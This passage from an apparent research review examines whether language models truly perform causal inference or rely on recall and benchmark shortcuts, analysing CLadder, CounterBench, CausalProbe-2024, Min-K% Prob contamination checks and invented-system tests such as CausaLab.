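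Recall may also depend on familiar names, so the researchers kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers. The four models they tested this way, which didn't include GPT-OSS, still seldom gave the original answers. However, most of the models they examined did worst when at least half, but not all, of the details were invented, perhaps because real names then appeared with false facts.

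More reasoning didn't close the gap. GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at its highest. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data is searchable, the size of the gap had no clear correlation with how common an article's names were in that data (−0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03).

So familiar content can help a model in some way other than by supplying the answer. GPT-4o's 5-point gap on CLadder's nonsense questions is similar in size and may have a similar cause. The drop of more than 30 points on Yamin and colleagues' atypical stories is far too large to explain this way.

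### Hard-to-read names and surviving shortcuts

Nonsense names make a question harder to read as well as harder to answer from memory, so a gap may overstate how much a model relies on recall. The anti-commonsense questions use ordinary words, so they can roughly separate these two difficulties. GPT-4o lost 1.9 points when an unrelated noun replaced the effect and another 3.1 when nonsense words replaced both names. This suggests that the strange words caused more than half of its gap, although differences this small are uncertain.

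People might also make more mistakes with unfamiliar names, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they had only been reciting causal facts. In METER, people answered over 90% of the questions correctly despite unexpected causal links, but the passages used ordinary words. A fair comparison would test the same people and models on the same questions with both familiar and unfamiliar names. Until someone does this, a gap of a few points is poor evidence that a model can't make causal inferences.

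A small gap has the opposite problem, because renaming leaves many shortcuts intact. Take the coffee question with nonsense names. A model can answer "yes" simply because 66% is more than 42%. Now suppose there is a third variable, "qelp":

| Share of people with msad | Without xacx | With xacx |
|---|---|---|
| People without qelp | 30% | 20% |
| People with qelp | 80% | 70% |
| Everyone | 42% | 66% |

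The last row differs so much from the others because 92% of people with xacx also have qelp, compared with 24% of people without xacx. If qelp causes both xacx and msad, one has to compare people with the same qelp status, and xacx lowers the chance of msad by 10 points. If xacx causes qelp, which causes msad, and nothing confounds the relation, the last row is the right comparison and xacx raises the chance of msad by 24 points.

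A model that always compares the last two percentages will answer "yes" in both cases, whatever the variables are called. Its accuracy will therefore be the same with familiar and made-up names, and it will be high if the test contains few reversals like this one. Renaming can show that a model doesn't need familiar words, but testing whether it uses the causal graph requires keeping the names and numbers the same and reversing the arrow between xacx and qelp.

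## Formal causal questions generated by a program

Because a program writes CLadder's questions, anyone can run it again to get questions that no model was trained on. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that this doesn't solve the problem of contamination, because a model can learn how the program writes questions without having been trained on the ones in the test. Their audit is a detailed critique of the idea that high CLadder scores are evidence of causal inference.

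### How CLadder builds a question

Jin and a different group of colleagues wrote the program behind CLadder. It makes a question in five steps:

1. It picks a causal graph, such as one in which a confounder affects both a treatment and recovery.
2. It picks one of ten types of question, for example whether the treatment would raise the chance of recovery.
3. It picks probabilities for each variable given its direct causes.
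4. It calculates the correct answer from the graph and the probabilities.
5. It fills in sentence templates, so that the graph, some of the numbers and the question become a short story in English.

The wording varies, so for the same numbers the correct answer can be "yes" when the question is about an increase and "no" when it is about a decrease.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes this setup as a closed environment because each question contains all the information needed to answer it. A model needs no medical knowledge, and it can't look up the answer because the numbers are newly generated.

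Researchers found this convincing. According to Clarke and colleagues, the CLadder paper has more than 380 citations, and over 20 other evaluations have used its data. Some of those evaluations used the program's 41,748 demonstration questions as a fixed test, which gives up the program's main advantage, that it can generate new questions. Jin and colleagues themselves wrote that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes.

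### Memorising questions and learning patterns

A student who has worked through hundreds of an examiner's old papers may do well on a new one without understanding the subject if the examiner has habits, such as usually making the longest option the right one. The student hasn't memorised the new questions, so changing their numbers wouldn't reveal the lack of understanding.

Questions written by a program also follow patterns, which recur in every set the program produces. This makes the patterns hard to detect with the usual checks. Shrestha and colleagues found no signs that models had memorised CLadder, but a model could have learned the program's patterns without being able to recite any of the questions.

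To test how well such patterns alone predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and used them to train and test a random forest, a standard statistical classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of simple checks. The classifier did not have access to the causal graph. Its inputs were the length of the question, the number of probabilities in it, the first, second and last of those probabilities, which of them was larger, some of their products, and whether the text contained phrases such as "increase" or "less likely". They trained it on most of the questions and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with different splits until every question had been used for testing.

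It got 87% right. The table compares it with two language models that had no such training, OLMo-3.1-32B and GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting. Clarke and colleagues think OLMo-3.1-32B is unlikely to have seen CLadder.

| Question type | What it asks | Random forest | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | would an intervention raise the chance of an outcome? | 96.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
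| Effect on the treated | would those who got the treatment have done worse without it? | 99.0% | 47.5% | 88.6% |
| Marginal | how likely is something overall? | 93.8% | 54.5% | 98.9% |
| Correlation | does observing one thing change the chance of another? | 90.4% | 53.2% | 94.2% |
| Explaining away | are two causes linked once their common effect is known? | 92.2% | 70.1% | 98.3% |
| Natural direct effect | what is the effect apart from a mediator? | 81.2% | 70.7% | 89.6% |
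| Natural indirect effect | what is the effect through a mediator? | 81.5% | 60.2% | 93.3% |
| Collider bias | is a correlation within a selected group causal? | 100.0% | 50.0% | 94.5% |
| Backdoor adjustment | which method of comparison is correct? | 62.2% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | what would have happened otherwise, under fixed rules? | 48.6% | 63.2% | 94.0% |
| All | | 86.8% | 63.9% | 94.7% |

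Some of the patterns are visible in the program's code. For collider bias, the correct answer depends only on whether the question is phrased as "does X affect Y" (always no) or "does X not affect Y" (always yes). The program prints a correlation in the question but never uses it to determine the answer. In one set of demonstration questions, the causes in each of the 37 stories with ordinary names consistently have effects in the same direction, so knowing the story is often enough to answer the question.

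Earlier research had missed this. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) showed that single words and pairs of words in the question predict the correct answers on many popular tests, but Clarke and colleagues report that it ranked CLadder among the tests least open to such shortcuts. That ranking doesn't contradict the later finding, because a check for telltale words can't detect a rule like "answer yes if the second percentage is larger", which doesn't depend on any particular word.

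Language models can also learn these patterns, or at least something that works as well. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on the published questions and tested them on the new ones. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52% and 64%. After 2,000 examples all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The training rewarded only the final yes or no, and the smallest model improved about as fast as the largest. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were learning something superficial.

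The improvement was probably superficial, but the scores can't confirm this, because a model that learned the correct formulas would also have improved. The experiment does show that training on old questions can produce high scores on new ones, so using new questions doesn't rule out the effect of earlier training on CLadder.

GPT models have probably trained on CLadder's questions, which have been online since 2023 and which people have copied into many public repositories. Clarke and colleagues cite another team who noticed OpenAI's o4-mini producing CLadder-style text without being asked for it. They point out that scores have climbed steadily with release date, from slightly above chance to more than 90%. But newer models are also larger and better at reasoning, so the trend could come from either training on the questions or greater ability.

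### When comparing two percentages is enough

The most important shortcut concerns questions about the average treatment effect. Many of these questions give the chance of an outcome without the treatment, then the chance with it, and ask whether the treatment would increase the chance of that outcome. Clarke and colleagues plotted the first two probabilities in each question against each other. They found that, when questions with "increase" and questions with "decrease" are considered separately, those two numbers separate the yes answers from the no answers almost perfectly, even though some questions supply seven probabilities.

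Comparing the two numbers is the right method when nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome, as in the example with xacx and qelp, but it can give the wrong answer when something does.

A well-known comparison of two kidney-stone treatments from 1986 shows how. These are the success rates:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 93% | 73% | 78% |
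| Keyhole surgery | 87% | 69% | 83% |

Keyhole surgery had a higher overall success rate than open surgery, 83% against 78%. But open surgery did better for both small and large stones. The overall figures are misleading because doctors mostly chose open surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat. About three quarters of open surgery patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of keyhole patients.

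Stone size affects both the choice of treatment and the chance of success, so it is a confounder, and the adjustment formula applies. About 51% of all patients had small stones and 49% had large ones. If everyone had open surgery, the success rate would be 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73%, or about 83%. If everyone had keyhole surgery, it would be 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69%, or about 78%. Without the adjustment, the rates are about 78% for open surgery and 83% for keyhole surgery.

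A model that compares the overall rates would say that open surgery doesn't raise the chance of success, while one that uses the graph would say that it does. Such reversals must be rare in the average treatment effect questions that Clarke and colleagues plotted, because comparing the overall rates almost always gives the right answer. We would therefore expect a score of 97% on such questions both from a model that accounts for confounding and from one that ignores it.

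The kidney-stone figures would make a poor test question. They are a standard example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when the data are split into groups, and many textbooks and websites print them with the answer. A model could recognise them and answer "open surgery" from memory. A test would have to change the story and the numbers. It would also have to include versions where adjustment makes no difference, so that a model couldn't succeed by always picking the option that looks worse in the combined data.

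Two results in the table also complicate the audit. OLMo-3.1-32B answered 97.3% of the average treatment effect questions correctly before any fine-tuning, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 87.6% correctly, although Clarke and colleagues chose both as models that had probably not seen CLadder. Models evidently don't need to learn this shortcut from CLadder, because comparing the two percentages is the obvious thing to do with them.

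### Questions with parts missing

Clarke and colleagues then removed from the questions information that a causal calculation needs: the background conditions, the description of the graph, or both. When they tested five frontier models on the shortened questions, overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Next, Clarke and colleagues removed the first probability, the second probability, or all the information of that kind. This lowered scores more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers had expected 50%, because the answer could no longer be calculated. They conclude that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning.

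I don't think that follows. If a model does well on a test like this with part of each question removed, the rest of the question predicts the answer. That is a flaw in the test, but it doesn't show whether or how the model uses the missing part when it's there.

Without its graph, the kidney-stone question still has to include the numbers that the correct formula needs, which are the success rates for each treatment and stone size and the share of patients with large stones. There would be little reason to mention that share unless the solver was meant to average over stone size. Most readers would also guess that stone size affects the choice of surgery, not the reverse. A model that uses the graph whenever it is given could therefore often reconstruct it when it is missing.

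The scores without probabilities also have explanations other than memorization of CLadder. Collider-bias answers never depended on a probability, and deterministic counterfactuals follow from fixed rules. These two types make up 14% of the questions, so if the totals cover all ten types, a model that got them right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. Ordinary knowledge could raise the score further. When the causes in a story have the same direction of effect as in real life, a model can guess without the numbers that, for example, smoking makes lung disease more likely. The model would then be recalling facts about smoking rather than questions from CLadder.

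Researchers earlier had the same argument about natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Classifiers given only the hypothesis did better than chance, which suggested that models trained on the full task might be ignoring the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this by editing the premise so that the correct answer changed. Models given both sentences could change their answers to match, even when the hypothesis alone strongly suggested the old answer.

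That finding came from one model type and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and had more mixed results, with some models still relying on the partial cues, depending on the task and the data. The suspicion about CLadder is therefore reasonable, but settling it requires questions in which a change to the graph also changes the right answer, and Clarke and colleagues deleted graphs rather than reversing them.

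### Deleting a single word

They also deleted one token at a time from questions for GPT-5.2 and ran each version 100 times. GPT-5.2 answered one marginal question correctly every time, but when they removed "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong nearly every time. It answered another question, almost identical apart from the names, correctly only 8% of the time, and removing any one of several unimportant words raised that to nearly 100%.

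This is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 wasn't calculating these answers reliably, but weaker evidence that the model was using patterns learned from CLadder. A rule like "compare the first two percentages" would work just as well without the word "hard".

A rough guess at a sum would be more fragile. Suppose 40% of people are hard-working, and 60% of them and 45% of everyone else succeed. The overall success rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45%, which is 51%. A model that has to say immediately whether success is more likely than failure is nearly guessing, and a small change in wording may be enough to change its answer. The experiment seems to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which got 74.9% of the marginal questions right. With reasoning it got 99.1%, which leaves little room for swings of this size.

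### CounterBench

If the models learned only CLadder's patterns, they should do badly on similar questions from a different program. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions about made-up variables. *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Blorn causes Fizo, either of the two causes Plim, and a chain of further causes leads from Plim to Jext. The question is whether, given that Plim happened, Jext would still happen without Fizo.

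If Fizo never occurs without Blorn, then the fact that Plim occurred means that Blorn did too. If Fizo is then removed and Blorn is left unchanged, Blorn still causes Plim, which leads to Jext, so the answer is yes.

The frontier models in the audit scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about chance level, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues see this as confirming that success on CLadder doesn't generalise.

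But the scores are suspiciously low. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 50.3% on CounterBench and 94.0% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which are much the same kind of question. Avsian and colleagues, who asked models to reason step by step before answering, got far better results from older and smaller ones:

| Model | CounterBench accuracy, step by step |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% |
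| Gemma 3 27B | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.8% |

It's hard to believe that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 can do this and GPT-5.5 can't. The most likely explanation is the set-up. Clarke and colleagues used what they call a one-word prompt, whose wording they don't print, and a model that must answer in one word can't write out the steps from Plim back to Blorn. That could explain the scores of models tested without reasoning, but not obviously those of models tested with it, which can think before they answer. There may have been a mistake in the prompt or the scoring, but that is a guess. The only model both teams tested, Qwen2.5 3B, scored 50.5% both times, so comparing its results doesn't settle the matter.

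Even taken at face value, the CounterBench scores fit badly with the audit's main hypothesis. The open models fine-tuned on 4,000 CLadder questions scored 59% to 72% on CounterBench, up from about 50%. If GPT models had learned the same patterns in training, one would expect them to benefit in the same way, but they didn't. Clarke and colleagues themselves note that the frontier models don't seem to rely on the combination of features that the random forest and the fine-tuned models use.

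The random forest's 79.1% on CounterBench is also odd, because the forest did no better than chance on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals. Whatever helped it on CounterBench presumably came from other types of question and happened to match the answers. CounterBench probably has surface patterns of its own, so a high score there needs the same scrutiny as a high score on CLadder.

### Mistakes that a shortcut would have avoided

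GPT models' errors on CLadder are more informative than their correct answers. On questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, comparing two probabilities almost always gives the right answer, and the random forest scored 99.0%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with reasoning, scored between 88% and 89%. They would have scored higher by always using this shortcut, so they did something else on at least some of these questions.

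Collider bias questions have the simplest pattern, since the wording alone gives the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 69.7% of them right and GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 58.6%. These models apparently didn't learn this pattern from CLadder in training.

On deterministic counterfactuals, by contrast, the random forest found nothing useful, yet GPT-5.5 with reasoning still scored 94.0%. The patterns in the audit can't explain that score, though a better classifier might find a pattern that this one missed.

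Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81.4% to 94.7%. A model needs to write out its working to calculate a weighted average, but hardly needs to do so to see which of two percentages is larger. GPT-5.5 with reasoning did about as well on demonstration questions that reverse the usual directions of the causes (94.5%) as on ordinary ones (94.2%), so it can't have been answering from the story alone.

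None of this shows that the models reason soundly about causes. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to CLadder questions that changed an earlier statement, so the models had to work out the answer again. Accuracy fell by about 20%, more than when they added irrelevant information. A model that had learned to pick certain numbers out of a familiar template would fail in this way.

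The extra sentence also makes the question longer and harder. Xu and colleagues checked whether this explained the lower scores on school maths problems, where they could count the steps. Models did worse on changed problems with three steps than on original ones with seven, so the number of steps wasn't the main cause. Xu and colleagues didn't report the same check for CLadder, and a correction at the end of a question may be confusing in itself.

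The suspicion raised in the audit is harder to dismiss for GPT models that answer immediately. GPT-5.5 without reasoning scored lower overall than the random forest, and a mixture of simple comparisons, domain knowledge and guesswork could account for its total score.

### Three remedies

Clarke and colleagues suggest three ways forward. The first is a program whose questions contain only patterns that also hold in the real world. They doubt that anyone could write one without using real systems directly. But a more modest version seems feasible. It could produce equal numbers of confounded questions where the raw comparison misleads and where it doesn't, or vary the answer to collider questions.

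The second is to keep the program and its questions private, as the organisers of some competitions in causal inference have done. This would prevent models from learning patterns in the program's questions during training. It wouldn't have stopped OLMo from getting 97.3% by comparing two percentages, since OLMo probably hadn't seen CLadder. Secrecy would also make it harder for researchers to find such patterns. Clarke and colleagues discovered several of them by reading CLadder's code, which they could only do because it was public.

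The third is to always report the score of a simple model trained on the same data. This takes little effort and would have prevented a lot of overconfidence about CLadder. The comparison is most useful when broken down by question type. GPT-5.5 beats the random forest by only 8 points overall, but it leads by 45 points on deterministic counterfactuals and trails on the effect of treatment on the treated. The comparison is also a little unfair to the language model, which hasn't been given thousands of labelled examples, unless they were in its training data.

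## Causal relations published after training or invented for the test

Researchers can rule out verbatim recall of a causal graph by testing a model on one that didn't exist when its training ended. They can use material published after the training cutoff, such as a recent medical paper, or invent a system with its own causal graph. New papers describe the real world, so the model's training data may already include much of what they contain. An invented system avoids this problem, but a good score on it doesn't show that the model would be useful to a scientist.

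### Four graphs from recent research

Srivastava and colleagues collected four expert-drawn causal graphs from papers that appeared after 2021, and tested on them a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended that year. The last column gives the F1 score of the best method that used only GPT-4.

| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Experts' procedure | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | kept arrows that at least two of five experts had drawn | 0.56 |
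| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 20 | 7 to 12 experts agreed on a graph in workshops | 0.60 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 138 | same procedure | 0.05 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 10 | listed ten arrows that must exist and ten that can't | 0.31 |

The method is a breadth-first search from *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*. GPT-4 first lists the variables that none of the others cause. It then lists the variables that each of those causes, and repeats this step for each new variable until it has covered the whole graph. This takes about one prompt per variable, far fewer than asking about every pair would take.

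The same search scored 0.93 on the Asia network. Srivastava and colleagues compare this with 0.54 for Alzheimer's (their full table gives 0.56) and conclude that the public networks make language models look better at causal discovery than they are.

GPT-4 was given no data in these tests, so its answers had to come from its training. For COVID-19 in the lungs, its precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.45 correspond to ten arrows, nine of them correct. An arrow placed at random would be correct 18% of the time. The graph was published in February 2022, too late for GPT-4 to have copied it, but doctors had already been writing about COVID-19 for two years and about lungs for much longer. If a new paper restates old facts, a model that learned those facts in training will do well on it without inferring anything from evidence.

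### Combining GPT-4's graph with the PC algorithm

Srivastava and colleagues also tested statistical methods, including the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. PC starts by joining every pair of variables with a line. It then deletes the line between two variables if they are independent when it holds some set of other variables fixed. If smoking affected cancer only through tar, and no hidden factor affected both, smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar would get cancer equally often, so PC would delete the line between smoking and cancer.

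Next it looks for common effects, as in the Corr2Cause example. If A and C each have a line to B but are independent of each other, both lines must be arrows pointing to B. Further rules give some of the remaining lines a direction, for example by ruling out loops. The rest stay undirected because the data fit either direction.

The hybrid method changes two of these steps. PC may not delete a line between two variables that GPT-4 has connected, and it adopts GPT-4's directions before working out the rest. The reported precision and recall imply these numbers of arrows:

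| Method | Alzheimer's: drawn | Correct (of 19) | F1 | COVID-19 in the lungs: drawn | Correct (of 20) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 13 | 9 | 0.56 | 10 | 9 | 0.60 |
| PC alone | 20 | 10 | 0.51 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| PC with GPT-4's graph | 26 | 15 | 0.67 | 25 | 16 | 0.71 |

The hybrid method draws many more arrows than GPT-4. About half of the extra arrows are wrong, but F1 still rises because GPT-4 missed so many correct ones. On the COVID-19 graph, PC alone found only one correct arrow, and the hybrid method found seven that GPT-4 had missed, probably because GPT-4's directions helped PC orient other lines.

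The gain varies with the data. When Srivastava and colleagues changed the equations or the noise, the hybrid method always beat PC alone on Alzheimer's, but in one version it scored 0.54, slightly less than GPT-4 alone.

The data were also simulated from the experts' graphs, so they agree with the experts even where the experts may be wrong about the disease. The hybrid result does little to show whether GPT-4 can infer causes from evidence, because PC did all the inference from data. But it does show that GPT-4's knowledge can be useful even when incomplete.

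### Questions from the 2024 news

Chi and colleagues based their test, CausalProbe-2024, on BBC and Guardian news articles from January to April 2024. All four models they tested had earlier training cutoffs, from September 2021 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus.

GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the questions, each with a short background passage. For the Easy version, it imitated example questions. For the Hard version, it summarised an article, extracted some causes and effects, invented some false ones, and turned both into answer options. Each version has 3,461 questions. The table compares them with three older sets:

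| Question set | Source | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | text from before 2011 | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | text from before 2020 | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | written by ChatGPT | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe Easy | 2024 news | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe Hard | 2024 news | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

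All four models did worst on the news questions. Chi and colleagues argue that news is close to everyday life and contains few technical terms, so the models must have done worse mainly because the material was new. They take this as evidence that the models only retrieve causal knowledge (level 1) and can't deduce it (level 2).

### A check for prior exposure

Chi and colleagues used Min-K% Prob, a method for estimating whether a model was trained on a given text, to confirm that the news questions were new to the models. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. It assumes that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a very low probability, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them.

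The method takes the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. It keeps the least likely tokens, typically the bottom 20%, and averages the logarithms of their probabilities. For a ten-token sentence, it keeps two tokens. If their probabilities are 1/10 and 1/1,000, the score is (−2.3 − 6.9)/2 = −4.6. If they are 1/2 and 1/4, the score is about −1.0. The higher score suggests that the sentence was in the training data.

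Min-K% Prob is only moderately reliable. Shi and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia articles from before and after the models' training. Its average AUC was 0.72, so it scored a seen text above an unseen one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It did worse on short texts.

Chi and colleagues report the scores without the minus sign, so a smaller number means more predictable text. For Llama 3, on the least predictable 20% of tokens, the scores were 12.2 for COPA, 13.0 for e-CARE, 7.3 for CausalProbe Easy and 7.8 for CausalProbe Hard. They take CausalProbe's smaller numbers as a sign that its text is newer to the model. This reverses the original method, in which predictable text is more likely to come from the training data. *Gap-K%* (2026) gives the same rule as the original method.

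Llama 3's training data ended in March 2023, too early to include CausalProbe. Yet the scores, interpreted correctly, would suggest that it was more likely to have trained on CausalProbe than on COPA. A more likely explanation for the scores is that the two sets contain different kinds of text. COPA's items are a sentence or two long, and *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) notes that Min-K% scores depend on length and fluctuate on short texts. GPT-3.5-Turbo's plain prose may also be easy for another language model to predict.

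So the check doesn't support the claim that CausalProbe was new to the models. The publication dates do support it, and they are much better evidence. They are also the only evidence for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because OpenAI no longer provides the token probabilities that Min-K% Prob needs.

### Newer or just harder?

A drop in performance on new material suggests recall only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, but in both studies they probably are harder.

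The Easy and Hard versions of CausalProbe come from the same articles and are equally new, yet every model scored 5 to 7 points lower on the Hard version. GPT-3.5-Turbo also scored 13 points lower on e-CARE than on COPA, although both could have been in its training data, and only 8 points lower on CausalProbe Easy than on e-CARE. Three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, even though CausalNet is newer. Chi and colleagues suggest that CausalNet resembles ChatGPT's training data because ChatGPT wrote it. But GPT-3.5-Turbo also wrote CausalProbe, so that can't easily explain why CausalNet was so much easier than CausalProbe.

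Some of the answers may also be wrong or impossible to work out from the passage. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the Hard questions with the whole article available, but when it answered them from only a short passage, it disagreed with the answer key on a third of them. Thirteen volunteers answered a sample of 260 Hard questions, three people per question, and at least two of the three got the right answer on 232. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 69.8% on those 232, less than 3 points above its score on the full set, so bad questions explain only a small part of its errors.

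Seventeen volunteers averaged 87% on a trial set of 20 Hard questions, well above any of the models. This is good evidence that the models of early 2024 were worse than people at answering causal questions about a passage. It doesn't show that the models had relied on recall for COPA. The volunteers didn't take COPA, so it is unclear how much harder the news questions are for someone who reasons about both. Questions made in the same way from old articles would have been a fairer comparison.

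The Alzheimer's result has similar problems. The Alzheimer's graph has 19 arrows and the Asia graph has eight, though Srivastava and colleagues describe them as similar in size. The five Alzheimer's experts also disagreed substantially with one another, so an individual expert might score well below 1 against the consensus. GPT-4's score of 0.56 is hard to judge without knowing how an individual expert would score.

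GPT-4 could not have seen any of the four new graphs in training, yet its scores on them vary widely, from 0.05 on the graph with 63 variables to 0.60. The experts had classified only 20 of the 110 possible arrows in the bus delay graph, so many of the arrows GPT-4 drew there may have been neither right nor wrong. Large graphs are difficult even when they are old. In the recall probes, for example, GPT-4 did worse on the arrows of the older, larger graphs Child, Insurance and Alarm than it did on the new Alzheimer's graph.

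Srivastava and colleagues later repeated the test with GPT-4-Turbo, whose training data ended after the new graphs appeared. Its scores were generally similar to GPT-4's, though better on the Alzheimer's graph and slightly worse on the graph for COVID-19 in the lungs. This fits their view that a model rarely memorises a graph from one or two papers. It also suggests that GPT-4's low scores were not mainly due to the graphs being new.

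All of this material was published before the training cutoffs of current GPT models, so they may have been trained on it. Srivastava and colleagues recommend collecting new graphs from each year's papers. The BBC and Guardian articles have the same problem, but they are easier to replace because newspapers publish more every day, while expert panels rarely publish causal graphs.

### An invented laboratory

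Invented systems don't go out of date if a program generates a new one for every test. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the model in charge of a simulated laboratory full of crystals. Each crystal has properties such as temperature, pressure and conductivity, and these determine the frequency at which it resonates. The program randomly chooses which properties affect each other, which affect the frequency, and by how much.

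The model starts with two records of earlier measurements. It can then experiment on one crystal by adjusting a property and observing what else changes. Finally, it must predict the frequency of a second crystal that it can't experiment on. The second crystal follows the same equations but has different properties.

Here is a simple case with invented numbers. Raising the temperature by 10 raises conductivity by 5 and frequency by 25. Raising conductivity by 10 raises frequency by 10 and doesn't affect temperature. So each unit of conductivity adds 1 to the frequency. Of the 25 in the temperature experiment, 5 came through conductivity, and the other 20 came directly from temperature, which is 2 per degree. If a crystal with a temperature of 30 and a conductivity of 50 resonates at 130, the equation must be:

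frequency = 20 + 2 × temperature + conductivity

A second crystal with a temperature of 40 and a conductivity of 20 should therefore resonate at 120. A model that attributed the whole 25 to temperature and ignored conductivity would predict 155.

Yang and colleagues scored the prediction and the graph separately. They tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 on 50 systems of each size, with GPT-5.2 set to high reasoning effort. The number of variables includes the frequency.

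| Variables | Average arrows | GPT-5-mini: correct predictions | GPT-5.2: correct predictions | GPT-5-mini: graph F1 | GPT-5.2: graph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 90% | 100% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 48% | 94% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 18% | 92% | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 24% | 80% | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 10.3 | 16% | 64% | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The models can't have produced these results by recalling the graph, because it didn't exist until the program generated it. Knowledge of physics doesn't help much either, since the program ignores how temperature and pressure behave in real crystals. The models may well have learned from their training text to change one thing at a time and solve for the unknowns, but they still had to apply that method to new measurements.

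The graph scores are better evidence of causal inference than the predictions, because a model can predict frequencies by fitting a formula to the records without considering what causes what. In a version with six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly from 20 records, but its graph had an F1 of only 0.47. It found the arrows into frequency and left out nearly all the others. Yang and colleagues present this as a gap between prediction and understanding of the mechanism. It was also a sensible response, since the task required only the equation for frequency. When GPT-5.2 had five records and 20 experiments instead, its F1 rose to 0.80.

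Even the lowest graph scores in the table are well above chance. In the seven-variable systems, GPT-5-mini scored 0.52, while a random graph with the same number of arrows would score roughly 0.25 to 0.3, since arrows join about half of the pairs of variables.

### Why scores fall as the systems grow

The larger systems are harder. Frequency never causes anything in the main test, so there are 12 possible graphs with three variables and about 242 million with seven. A model equally reliable at each step will also make more mistakes when there are more steps. If it got each arrow right 97% of the time, it would get every arrow right in about 92% of three-variable systems and 73% of seven-variable ones.

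GPT-5.2's prediction accuracy fell a little more steeply than that, from 100% to 64%. GPT-5-mini's fell from 90% to 16%, far too steeply for a constant error rate per arrow. The comparison is rough, because a correct prediction doesn't depend on every arrow, but it suggests that GPT-5-mini made more errors per step as well as having more steps to complete.

A short program could in principle get every system in the main test right, so lack of information doesn't explain the model's mistakes. The test has no random noise, so adjusting each property once shows its total effect on everything else, and algebra can then separate the direct effects from the indirect ones. If all the properties are adjustable, six experiments are enough for seven variables, and the model is allowed 24.

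Yang and colleagues found several reasons for the models' failures. GPT-5-mini usually stopped after using about half of its experiments. When it failed, its final equation often contradicted measurements it had already made. Asking it to check its hypothesis against those measurements before answering raised its share of correct predictions on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

The model also chose its experiments badly. When the researchers gave it the results of well-chosen experiments, it got 90% of the four-variable predictions right, but its graphs became slightly less accurate, with F1 falling from 0.79 to 0.73. So the better data helped it find the equation for frequency but not the other arrows in its graphs.

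Harder arithmetic also had a large effect on predictions. When the equations for the same four-variable graphs included squares, GPT-5-mini's share of correct predictions halved to 24%, while its graph score fell only from 0.79 to 0.74.

These weaknesses in planning, checking and calculating make the models unreliable experimenters, but they don't suggest that the correct answers came from recall. A person working by hand would probably also do worse with seven variables than with three, though Yang and colleagues didn't test people.

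### Comparing GPT with a statistical algorithm

*CausaLab* doesn't include a statistical algorithm for comparison. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) does, using other invented systems with random noise and a limited number of experiments. Its adapted version of PC chooses experiments to settle the directions of the remaining lines.

| Method | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|
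| PC with experiments | 0.427 | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.317 | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.229 | 9.27 |
| Random graph | 0.236 | not given |

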